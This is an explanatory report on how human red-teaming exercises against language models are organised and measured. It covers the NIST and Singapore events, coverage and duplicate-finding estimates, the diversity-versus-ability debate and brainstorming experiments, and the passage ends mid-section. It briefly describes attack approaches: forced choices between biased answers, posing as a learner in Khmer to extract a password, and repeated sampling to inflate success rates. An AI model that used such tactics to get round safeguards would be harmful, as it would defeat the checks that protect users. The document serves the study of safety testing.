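# Group dynamics and idea diversity in human red-teaming of language models

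## How human red-teaming works and where red-teamers influence one another

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful, wrong or forbidden behaviour. In human red-teaming, people called red-teamers do this, usually by typing messages to a language model and reading its replies. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "blue team" fought a "red team" that played the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it for simulated attacks on networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. In AI red-teaming, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, testers are told what a model is not supposed to do and then prompt it with one strategy after another to make it do that.

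Developers use the results to repair a model or add safeguards around it. CSET cautions that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. The value of an exercise therefore depends on how widely the red-teamers search. That may depend on whether the organisers have people work alone or together, how much people see of one another's work, and what expertise and languages they bring.

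### Findings, failures and coverage

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot exercise that NIST, the US standards agency, held online in the autumn of 2024. In one of its three test scenarios, red-teamers tried to make a meal-planning system give harmful advice about food. Suppose four people attack a similar system, and the organisers have listed three risk areas: allergies, interactions between food and medicine, and eating disorders. Ana says she is allergic to peanuts and gets a recipe with peanut sauce. Ben words his request differently and gets a peanut dish for a guest with the same allergy. Carla gets a grapefruit breakfast for a man whose heart medicine makes grapefruit dangerous. Dev spends his hour on allergies and gets no harmful advice.

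A finding is one red-teamer's report of a failure, so the group has three findings. A failure is a distinct way in which the system goes wrong, however many times it is reported. Ana and Ben reported the same failure, so Ben's finding is a duplicate and the group has found two failures. Redundancy is the number of findings divided by the number of distinct failures they describe, here 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Coverage is the share of a system's failures, or of a list of risk areas, that an exercise reaches. The group found failures in two of the three listed areas, but nobody tried eating disorders, which is a gap in coverage. Nobody knows how many failures the system has in total, so the share the group found can't be calculated.

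These numbers depend on what a judge counts as a separate failure. If Ben had used shellfish instead of peanuts, one judge might have counted a single failure (the system ignores allergies) and another judge two. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce behaviour the judges count as a failure, so it doesn't measure how many different failures were found. Ana could repeat her peanut request fifty times and succeed every time, and the exercise would still have found one failure.

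Suppose the organisers had kept the four people apart, pooled their findings afterwards and removed the duplicates. Psychologists who study brainstorming call this a nominal group. In an interacting group, people hear or see each other's ideas as they work. At a shared table, Ben would have heard about the peanuts. He might then have left allergies alone and tried eating disorders, or he might have gone through every other nut. The question is which arrangement finds more distinct failures with the same people and the same hours.

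### An exercise from start to end

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), divides red-teaming into three stages: planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting with plans for improvement. Two exercises in Singapore show how these stages work in practice. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised both but made nearly opposite choices about contact between red-teamers.

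In Singapore's 2024 red-teaming exercise, red-teamers from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four language models for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, they met in online workshops before testing and listed the three main bias concerns in each country. A shared list like this directs effort towards harms that local experts recognise, and away from any harm that nobody mentioned in the workshops.

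Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies, recommends the reverse order. Red-teamers begin with open-ended testing and document any problems they find. The organisers turn the results into a list of harms, with definitions and examples, and give it to the red-teamers in later rounds. One person's idea can therefore reach someone who joined weeks later and never met them.

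**Instructions.** Written instructions often contain other people's ideas too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reprints the text that the AI company Anthropic gave to crowdworkers for an exercise published in 2022. The text lists four example topics, including asking for instructions on robbing a bank, and adds "please make up your own". In another exercise, the Korean university KAIST gave participants a card of attack strategies to consult if they got stuck. People who work from the same examples can start from the same ideas without ever talking to each other. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the tendency to stay close to a starting value, example or idea that someone has shown you. In creative work, this is called fixation, and new ideas copy features of earlier examples. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions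 only in simulations, with AI attackers in place of people.

Organisers draw red-teamers from contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary users (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*). The NIST pilot's organisers invited applications from security professionals, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers, among others. For Singapore's second exercise, in January 2026, partner institutes in 14 countries nominated people who spoke both English and a regional language.

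Red-teamers don't exchange ideas during recruitment, but recruitment affects how similar their ideas will be. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes several attacks by nationality. Vietnamese red-teamers quickly found a weakness in how the systems handled their language, and finished the easy challenges within 30 minutes. Cambodian red-teamers got a password out of a chatbot by posing, in Khmer, as a learner who wanted to be taught the word. The rules forbade collaboration, so if several members of a delegation did use the same trick, their shared language may be enough to explain it.

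Both Singapore exercises began with training. Humane Intelligence, an American organisation, ran the 2024 exercise with IMDA. According to Alyssa Yap and Teresa Tsukiji's *Event Report* (University of Tokyo, 2024), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence showed all the delegations examples of "fill in the blank" and "scenario" prompts. When the red-teamers compared notes the next day, the approach that had worked best was forcing the model to choose from a short list of biased answers, which closely resembles filling in a blank. The delegations may have discovered this approach because it works, or tried it first because of the training, but it isn't possible to tell which from the report. In 2026 the training covered particular attack styles, and red-teamers practised them on Gandalf, an online game where players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret.

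The two exercises differed at the probing stage. In 2024 each country sent a delegation of five red-teamers and one annotator, who checked their work. The delegations used the training day to plan how to elicit as many harmful answers as possible, then had two two-hour sessions, with prizes for individuals and teams. In 2026 IMDA turned the exercise into a contest in which each red-teamer had to extract hidden strings of text, called flags, from simulated applications. It banned collaboration and the sharing of flags, and it gave every red-teamer different flags so that a copied one would be useless.

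Despite the ban, red-teamers could still learn about one another's progress, because IMDA ran a live scoreboard and lowered the value of a challenge as more people solved it. A scoreboard doesn't reveal methods, but a red-teamer who is stuck can see from it that others have succeeded. Scoring also changes what people try to achieve. In a contest to break AI agents that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, the top five contestants tied at 924 breaks each, so speed alone decided which of them won $2,000 and which won $1,000. That rule gives contestants good reason to use attacks that work fast, even if someone else has already used them. In the 2024 Singapore exercise, IMDA designed the scoring partly to reward covering a range of bias categories and writing prompts that did not repeat one another.

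Other organisers deliberately give red-teamers ways to communicate. Zhang and colleagues planned a 45-minute exercise for a research workshop in which participants would sit in groups by area of expertise and write a one-page report, with a Discord server for discussion before, during and after the event. Microsoft suggests a shared spreadsheet so that red-teamers can get creative ideas from each other's examples and avoid duplicating them. Its guide cites no measurements of either benefit. The two benefits can also conflict, since a red-teamer who borrows an idea from the spreadsheet may submit a variation on a failure already listed there.

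Psychologists studying brainstorming have named three problems with talking at a table. Production blocking is the loss of ideas because members must wait their turn to speak. Evaluation apprehension is holding back ideas for fear of how others will judge them, and free riding is working less because others will produce the result. These problems may not fully carry over to red teams, because red-teamers spend much of their time typing to a model and waiting for its answer, which two people at one table can do at the same time.

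Someone has to judge whether each finding shows a failure. In Singapore in 2024, annotators in a different building graded the conversations as the red-teamers submitted them. In an online phase with more than 300 participants, 1,887 of 3,104 submissions (about 61 per cent) were confirmed as exploits, according to the trade magazine Campaign Asia. In other exercises, the red-teamers grade the model's replies themselves. If red-teamers receive verdicts while they are still probing, they learn which approach to repeat, so judges can influence the search as well as the count.

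Any comparison of red-teaming arrangements depends on removing duplicate findings, but public reports tend to give little detail about this step. Red-teamers in the 2024 in-person event produced 1,335 successful exploits, about 30 each. IMDA breaks these down by category of bias and used clustering to look for themes in the English ones, but its summary does not give the number of distinct failures, so readers cannot work out from it how many exploits were duplicates.

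Red-teamers can produce duplicates even when they work separately. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, most of them by AI companies. In some, testers with little time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful answers were easy to elicit there, while areas that took more work may have gone untested.

Microsoft recommends giving the people responsible for the product a short report with the main problems, a link to the raw data and a plan for the next round. Red-teamers may also report to each other, as they did after both Singapore exercises, when they met to discuss which techniques had worked. They had already finished probing, so the discussion could not make that day's findings more alike, but it could influence what they try next time.

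Outsiders often see little of this. The organisers in only three of the six cases in the 2024 review published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and Zhang and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements hide much of the practice.

### How many exercises use teams

Feffer and colleagues (2026) give the widest count of formats in an appendix covering 38 human red-teaming exercises. They list 14 as individual and 5 as team-based. They also list 11 as asynchronous, meaning that people worked on their own schedules, and 8 as synchronous. Each classification covers only half of the exercises. Feffer and colleagues had only public documents to work from, and these details are not public for many exercises.

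Matching the two lists against each other gives the following picture.

| | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Timing not listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| Team-based | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Format not listed | 2 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 19 | 38 |

The KAIST entry is uncertain because the paper elsewhere describes the exercise as asynchronous. That would move it from the third column to the second and make the totals 12 and 18.

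More of the exercises with a known format had people work alone than in teams. None of the 38 exercises is recorded as having a team work on its own schedule, so a comparison of team and individual exercises would also largely be a comparison of live events and remote work. The exercises also differ in their targets, their rules and the people they recruited.

The Anthropic exercise, with its four example topics, and the Gray Swan contest, with its leaderboard, are both listed as individual, but participants in neither worked in the isolation that the term "nominal group" implies. Conversations are documented even less. Feffer and colleagues warn that organisers of in-person events may have clarified the instructions aloud without the final report mentioning it.

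## Theory: how overlap between testers limits coverage

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* says that coverage is the main aim of AI red-teaming, judging by what practitioners do, but that the field lacks a coherent theory. Basic probability supplies part of one by showing how a group can report many findings and still miss half of a system's failures, and how much the group gains from people who search in different ways.

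### The coverage formula

Suppose a system has a fixed number of failures, and each red-teamer has some chance of finding each failure in the time available. Write pᵢⱼ for the chance that red-teamer i finds failure j. The chance that this person misses it is 1 − pᵢⱼ. If the red-teamers work independently, multiplying their chances of missing it gives the chance that they all do. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them finds it. Adding up the results for every failure gives the number of distinct failures the group can expect to find:

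expected distinct failures = Σⱼ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)]

Here Σⱼ adds over all failures and Πᵢ multiplies over all red-teamers. The expected number of findings, counting duplicates, is the sum of all the pᵢⱼ.

Suppose the meal-planning system has 12 failures. Six are obvious, such as the peanut recipes, and six are obscure, such as clashes between a food and a rarely prescribed medicine. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each have a 0.5 chance of finding any obvious failure and a 0.05 chance of finding any obscure one. Each tester expects 6 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.05 = 3.3 findings, so the group expects 13.2, counting duplicates.

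The chance that all four testers miss a given obvious failure is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so on average they find 5.6 of the six. The chance that all four miss a given obscure failure is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so on average they find 1.1 of those. In total, they report an average of 13.2 findings, which describe an average of 6.7 distinct failures.

Two pharmacists now replace Carla and Dev. Each has a 0.05 chance of finding each obvious failure and a 0.5 chance of finding each obscure one, the reverse of the testers they replace. The pharmacists are no better at red-teaming, since each still expects to find 3.3 failures. But every failure now has two testers who each have a 0.5 chance of finding it. The chance that all four miss a given failure is 0.5² × 0.95², or about 0.23, so the group expects to find 9.3 of the 12.

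Hiring more people like Ana is a slow way to get the same result:

| Team | Expected findings | Expected distinct failures | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people like Ana | 13.2 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Two like Ana, two pharmacists | 13.2 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| Eight like Ana | 26.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Sixteen like Ana | 52.8 | 9.4 | 5.6 |

The number of distinct failures a new red-teamer adds therefore depends on who is already on the team. A fifth red-teamer like Ana would add 0.4 distinct failures to those found by the original four people, while a pharmacist would add 2.5.

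The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a known concern. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, warns that adding more attacks is costly and doesn't guarantee coverage, because several people may exploit the same weakness. Open-ended instructions can increase this overlap, since red-teamers tend to drift towards familiar or easy targets. Rewarding people for finding harms that are easy to identify can also increase it.

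### When red-teamers' finds are correlated

The formula assumes that Ben's chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on whether Ana finds it. This may not hold if they have read the same examples or sat at the same table. For two people, the chance that at least one finds a failure is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both find it. If Ana and Ben each have a 0.5 chance and work independently, both succeed with probability 0.25 and at least one succeeds with probability 0.75. If they tend to try the same things, both might succeed with probability 0.4. The chance that at least one succeeds then falls to 0.6, but an organiser who looked only at individual scores would miss this because each person's chance is still 0.5.

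If four people like Ana overlapped completely, they would all find exactly the same failures. They would still expect 13.2 findings, but only 3.3 distinct failures, down from 6.7. If they avoided one another's failures as far as possible, they would expect 7.2 distinct failures. This is only half a failure more than 6.7, because they would have found nearly all the obvious failures anyway and none of them is good at finding the obscure ones.

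Contact could help more if it changed what people are able to find. Suppose Ana tells the others that she has dealt with allergies, and the group turns to medicines. If everyone's chance of finding each obscure failure rose from 0.05 to 0.15, and nothing else changed, four independent searchers would find an average of 8.5 distinct failures. Experiments are needed to determine whether real conversations have this effect or simply make people's searches more alike, because the formula can't predict it.

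Copying isn't always harmful either. If Ben finishes his own search and then repeats Ana's peanut request, the group has an extra finding and has lost nothing. Copying reduces coverage only if it takes time he would have spent on something new.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

Organisers of a real exercise don't know how many failures there are, but they can estimate the number from the overlap between red-teamers, using a method that ecologists call capture–recapture. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them, releases them and later makes a second catch. If 40 per cent of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40 per cent of the fish in the lake.

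Ana's list of failures can serve as the first catch and Ben's as the second. If Ana finds n₁ failures, Ben finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. If each finds 20 failures and 8 appear on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 20 / 8 = 50. They have found 32 distinct failures, so about 18 remain. If 16 appear on both lists, the estimate falls to 25. They have then found 24 distinct failures, so only one seems to remain.

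Copying can therefore make a poor search look complete. Suppose the system has 50 failures, and Ana and Ben share 16 because Ben copied many of hers. They have found 24 of the 50, or 48 per cent, but the estimate puts their coverage at 96 per cent. They have found fewer failures than a pair with 8 in common, but an organiser who trusted the estimate would have more reason to stop testing.

The estimate can also mislead when nobody copies. It makes a system look safer than it is when testers have similar strengths, and less safe when their strengths are opposite. In the 12-failure example, Ana and Ben would each expect to find 3.3 failures and to share about 1.5, mostly obvious ones. Putting those averages into the formula gives a total of about 7. Ana and a pharmacist would share only 0.3 failures on average, which gives a total of about 36.

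With a larger group, organisers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next finding will describe a new failure. They divide the number of failures that appear in only one finding by the total number of findings. If a red team has 100 findings that describe 40 distinct failures, and 15 of those failures appear only once, the next finding has about a 15 per cent chance of describing a new failure. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work he had done with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

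Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds many generated inputs to software to find errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even if testers have found no errors, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, because an error would be a kind of behaviour that nobody had seen before. A red team could sort a model's harmless replies into kinds and reason in the same way. But the limit only covers further attempts by the same people using the same methods, and a malicious user may search quite differently.

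The accuracy of the Good–Turing estimate also depends on the size of the exercise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, with N independent samples, the estimate's error is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95 per cent confidence, this limit is 52 percentage points for 100 findings, which is too wide to be useful. It would be 14 points for the 1,335 exploits from Singapore's 2024 in-person event. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/N, which means a typical error of less than 10 points for 100 findings.

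Both results depend on independent sampling, so copying undermines them. If someone reads the shared spreadsheet and reproduces 10 of the 15 failures that had appeared only once, the team has 110 findings, and only five failures appear once. The estimated chance that the next finding will be new falls from 15 per cent to under 5 per cent, even though nobody has tested anything new.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of failures. It squares the number of failures that appear once, divides that by twice the number that appear twice, and adds the result to the number of distinct failures found. If nine failures appeared twice before the copying, the estimate was 40 + 15²/18, or about 52. After the copying, five appear once and 19 appear twice, so the estimate falls to 40 + 5²/38, or about 41, and the team seems to have found almost everything.

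### Can a varied team beat an able one?

In the example, the pharmacists were as productive as the people they replaced. Organisers often face a harder choice between the best individual red-teamers and weaker ones who work differently. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that the group of weaker individuals can do better.

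Part of their evidence came from a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem-solver was a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. From its starting point, this solver checked the point one step ahead and moved there if the value was higher. It then did the same with four and eleven steps, and repeated the cycle until no step led to a higher value. In a group, each solver started where the last one had stopped, and the search ended when none of them could find a higher value.

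In one run with step lengths of up to 12, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 individually, and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. As groups, the random ten scored 94.7 and the best ten 93.2. Over 50 trials with step lengths of up to 20, random groups averaged 96.1 and groups of the best solvers averaged 93.5. The best solvers tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points. A group gets stuck only where every member gets stuck, just as a red team misses a failure only if every red-teamer misses it.

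Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four assumptions:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver always reaches the best solution;
- for any solution short of the best, some solver in the pool can improve on it;
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group will outperform the best members of a larger random draw. Because the draws allow repeats, the larger draw contains more copies of the single best solver as it grows, until the "best" group consists entirely of copies of that solver.

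In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together will reach the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes won't, and adding copies of that solver doesn't help. In her example, fifty random draws from a pool of six solvers will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be copies of the best one. She concluded that the theorem does not apply to hiring, because an employer can't clone job applicants.

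Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but she attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. By Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, the most diverse groups possible did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) defended part of the original result. They noted that the missing condition about equal values is easy to add. In their simulations, random groups beat the best solvers on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 random landscapes (sets of values around the circle). They also tested Thompson's explanation by building groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible. These groups beat the random ones, which suggests that coverage of methods matters more than randomness.

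Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the problem. Solvers that do well on one random landscape have no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in value, good solvers tended to do well on other landscapes of the same kind, as experts would. On sufficiently smooth landscapes, groups of the best solvers slightly outperformed random groups. Random groups outperformed them again when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths. Reducing group size helped the best solvers relative to random groups.

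Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, removed the clones and proved a theorem of similar form in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a replication that found Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability, although it sometimes may. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases but thinks one mechanism is worth keeping. In what he calls "baton-passing", one person makes progress from where another got stuck.

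Unlike the group in Hong and Page's task, a red team looks for many failures rather than one best answer, and its members needn't build on one another's work. The coverage formula therefore applies to red-teaming more directly than their theorem does, and it doesn't assume identical copies of any tester.

A more diverse team doesn't always find more distinct failures, though. Suppose the two pharmacists are only 40 per cent as good as before, with a 0.2 chance of finding each obscure failure and a 0.02 chance of finding each obvious one. Together with Ana and Ben, they would find 7.1 distinct failures on average. That still beats the 6.7 that four people like Ana would find, even though the mixed team would make only 9.2 findings in total, counting duplicates. If the pharmacists are only 20 per cent as good as before, the mixed team would average 6.1 distinct failures, fewer than the four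 people like Ana. An organiser choosing between such teams needs to know both how productive people are and how much their findings overlap.

### What counts as a failure

These estimates, like the counts, depend on how finely a judge separates failures. Suppose Ana and Ben each list 20 failures, and a judge who treats all allergies alike finds 8 matches. A judge who separates failures by allergy might find only 4. The capture–recapture estimate would then double from 50 to 100, even though the system and both lists stayed the same.

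*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped pieces of text by the words they shared, then used Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next piece would fall in a new group. In the finer of two groupings, two pieces counted as the same only if at least half of the distinct words in the pair appeared in both. Nearly every piece then formed its own group, and the estimated chance of a new one stayed near 100 per cent. A red team that counts every rewording as a separate failure will likewise seem to have an endless supply of failures left to find.

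Attack success rates avoid the problem of duplicates, but they are often hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison between two automated attacks on Meta's Llama 2 model, with reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The higher figure came from generating 392 replies to each harmful request and using a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while the lower figure came from a single reply.

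If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of K identical red-teamers, working independently, finds a particular failure. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the model set to give highly varied replies. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best specialised attack on the same model had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge.

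A team exercise can have a higher success rate than an individual one simply because more people are trying. Suppose four people each have an independent 30 per cent chance of getting a forbidden answer. If the organisers count a success when any member gets one, the team's success rate will be 76 per cent, even if the members never speak to each other.

An average success rate also doesn't show how success is spread across requests. If ten requests average 20 per cent because two always work and eight never do, more attempts won't help. If each of the ten works a fifth of the time, a persistent red-teamer will eventually succeed with all of them. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, changing the model's settings barely altered the average success rate for single attempts over most of the range, but it spread success across more requests and so raised the rate for repeated attempts.

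Someone also has to decide which replies are harmful, and their mistakes can make one of two equally safe systems look clearly worse. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful replies to half of all attacks. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 60 per cent. On the second, the judge recognises 76 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46 per cent.

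Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found similar problems in published research. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 66 reported attack success rates, but only 11 measured the diversity of attacks. Twenty-three papers gave no definition of harmfulness, and only five developed their own.

Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 replies to an automated attack, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the study's first author had labelled as successful attacks.

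Two of the judges ranked the two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's moderation tool put the success rate at 3.5 per cent for Llama 2 and 7.7 per cent for Llama 3, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, after missing many of Llama 3's replies to requests for fake news and other misinformation. The gap between the HarmBench rates was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels gave similar rates for the two models, 4.2 and 5.0 per cent.

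Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who knows little about a country may accept an invented claim about its history as plausible. In Singapore's 2024 exercise, each country's delegation had its own annotator, so someone with local knowledge could check the replies. But a delegation with a strict annotator would appear to find fewer failures than an equally good delegation with a lenient one.

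## Laboratory experiments: brainstorming together and apart

The coverage formula can't predict whether talking to other people helps someone find more failures. Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1950s with brainstorming experiments, in which people try to produce as many ideas as possible on a topic such as how to reduce unemployment. Although none of the participants were testing an AI system, the experiments roughly measure how many ideas groups lose by talking, and some isolate the reasons.

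### Osborn's claim and the first test

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised brainstorming in his 1953 book *Applied Imagination*. He gave groups four rules: produce as many ideas as you can, welcome strange ones, don't criticise, and build on what others suggest. According to Rietzschel's *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), Osborn thought that people normally hold back many of their ideas, that a group would produce more if it stopped judging them, and that a longer list would be more likely to contain an excellent one. In 1957 Osborn claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

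According to Diehl and Stroebe's *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Taylor, Berry and Block were the first to test this claim, in 1958. Their participants brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers then put the people who had worked alone into nominal groups of four, which had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had talked.

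Osborn's claim compares a person in a group with a person alone, so a fair test has to account for the number of people. Suppose Ana, working alone, thinks of 20 ways to make the meal-planning system fail, while she, Ben, Carla and Dev think of 40 together. The group produced twice as many ideas as Ana, but with four times as many people. If all four had worked alone and thought of 20 ways each, and 20 of the 80 were duplicates, they would have had 60 different ideas, so the group's 40 should be compared with 60. A nominal group provides this baseline by showing what the same number of people produce in the same time when contact neither helps nor hinders them.

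Talking groups have rarely produced as many ideas as nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled. Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments published between 1958 and 1984. Nominal groups had more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all of which used pairs, found no difference. Not all the participants were students. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, recruited 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff from the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M. Each person worked on some problems alone and comparable ones in a group of four, and the nominal groups again had more ideas.

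Bouchard and Hare (1970), whose experiment is among the 22, compared groups of five, seven and nine, and found that the gap between nominal and interacting groups widened as group size increased. The advantage of nominal groups is reliable enough to demonstrate in a classroom exercise, which Miller (2009) describes with data from 105 student groups in 12 classes. In their review, *Group Creativity*, Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020) call the loss in interacting groups robust, and note that people in North America, Western Europe and Japan nevertheless believe that groups do better.

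The evidence on quality is less consistent. In all six studies that added up every idea's quality ratings, nominal groups scored higher, but a longer list raises that total even if its ideas are no better. Studies that measured average quality, or the number of original or good ideas, gave mixed results. Rietzschel and Nijstad conclude that people who produce more ideas produce more good and more bad ones, while average quality stays about the same. For a red team that wants coverage, the number of different ideas is the more relevant measure, although an attack idea only becomes a finding if the attack works.

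### Do people in groups leave the work to others?

By 1987 psychologists had three main explanations for the loss: free riding, evaluation apprehension and production blocking. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments at Tübingen in West Germany to find out how much each contributed.

Diehl and Stroebe first examined free riding. In the usual experiment, people in an interacting group know that the experimenter will look at the group's total, while people working alone expect the experimenter to see their individual output. Group members can therefore more easily put in less effort. To separate the effect of this expectation from that of working in a group, Diehl and Stroebe varied what people expected in both conditions. They paid 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 to spend 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Half worked alone and half in groups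 of four. Within each half, some boys were told that the researchers would assess each person's ideas individually, and others that the researchers would pool the ideas of four people.

Nominal groups averaged 84.3 ideas under individual assessment and 64.7 under pooled assessment. Interacting groups averaged 32.3 and 23.7. Individual assessment helped, but interacting groups whose members knew they would be assessed individually still had only half as many ideas as nominal groups under pooled assessment, whose members had a reason to make less effort. Whether the boys worked together or apart accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in scores, and the assessment instructions for 8 per cent.

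Diehl and Stroebe suggest that free riding made so little difference because brainstorming is easy, and because the boys had to stay for the full 15 minutes whatever they did. Free riding causes much larger losses in tiring physical tasks such as pulling a rope.

People sometimes leave the work to others in idea tasks, though. Harkins and Petty (1982), whose work Diehl and Stroebe review, had groups think of uses for an object, write them on cards and drop the cards into a shared container. Nobody could tell who had written what. Participants who believed each member had a different object produced more ideas than those who believed everyone had the same one. They apparently worked harder when they didn't expect somebody else to supply the same ideas.

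### Does fear of judgement keep people quiet?

Osborn's rules forbid criticism, but people may still worry about what others think. Collaros and Anderson (1969) told the members of some groups that everyone else in their group had brainstormed in groups before. These groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members reported feeling inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe point out that people may also have held back because they thought their ideas were unnecessary in a group of supposed experts.

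Maginn and Harris (1980) found no such effect when they told people working alone that three judges were listening behind a one-way mirror. One of their topics was what would happen if everybody had an extra thumb on each hand. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people had little reason to fear giving a silly answer to that question, so they varied both the topic and the audience in their second experiment.

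In this experiment, 36 male psychology students worked alone on two topics for 15 minutes each. Half had to suggest ways to reduce the number of guest workers and to increase economic growth, two aims that most students at the university opposed. The others had to suggest ways to improve television entertainment and life in the suburbs. The experimenters told some students that judges behind a mirror would rate their ideas. They told others that teachers would show a video of them in psychology classes, and told the rest neither.

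Students without an audience averaged about 46 ideas per topic, compared with about 26 for students with one, whether they expected judges or classmates. The number of ideas fell by about 44 per cent on the controversial topics and 45 per cent on the others, although Diehl and Stroebe had expected a larger loss on the controversial ones.

Fear of judgement can therefore cost a person many ideas. But all these students worked alone, so the result doesn't show that fear is the reason groups do badly. If it is, people in groups must already be afraid, and outside judges should add little to their fear. People working alone should lose far more when judges appear. The third experiment tested this prediction with 64 students, who returned to the topic of guest workers. Diehl and Stroebe varied whether students worked alone or in fours, whether they faced both the judges and the video, and whether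 they expected individual or pooled assessment. The groups averaged the following numbers of ideas:

| | Pooled assessment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting group, no audience | 34.5 | 52.5 |
| Interacting group, judges and video | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| Nominal group, no audience | 82.0 | 102.0 |
| Nominal group, judges and video | 78.0 | 66.0 |

Averaged over both kinds of assessment, the audience reduced the nominal groups' output from 92 ideas to 72 and the interacting groups' output from 43.5 to 38. The nominal groups' larger drop fit the prediction, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. With only two groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it shows that fear of an outside audience can't account for most of the gap, because people who worked alone in front of judges produced far more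 ideas than unobserved interacting groups.

An audience of judges affected students who expected individual assessment but made almost no difference to those who thought the researchers would pool their ideas. An organiser who holds individuals accountable to prevent free riding may therefore also make them more nervous.

Diehl and Stroebe think the effect of accountability depends on what people believe the assessor wants. Their basic instructions asked for as many ideas as possible. Students who expected the researchers to count each person's ideas produced more, while those who expected judges to rate quality censored themselves and produced fewer.

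### The experiment with the lights

The fourth experiment was about production blocking. People at a table can't all talk at once, so some have to wait. The researchers couldn't remove this wait from ordinary groups, so they imposed it on people working alone.

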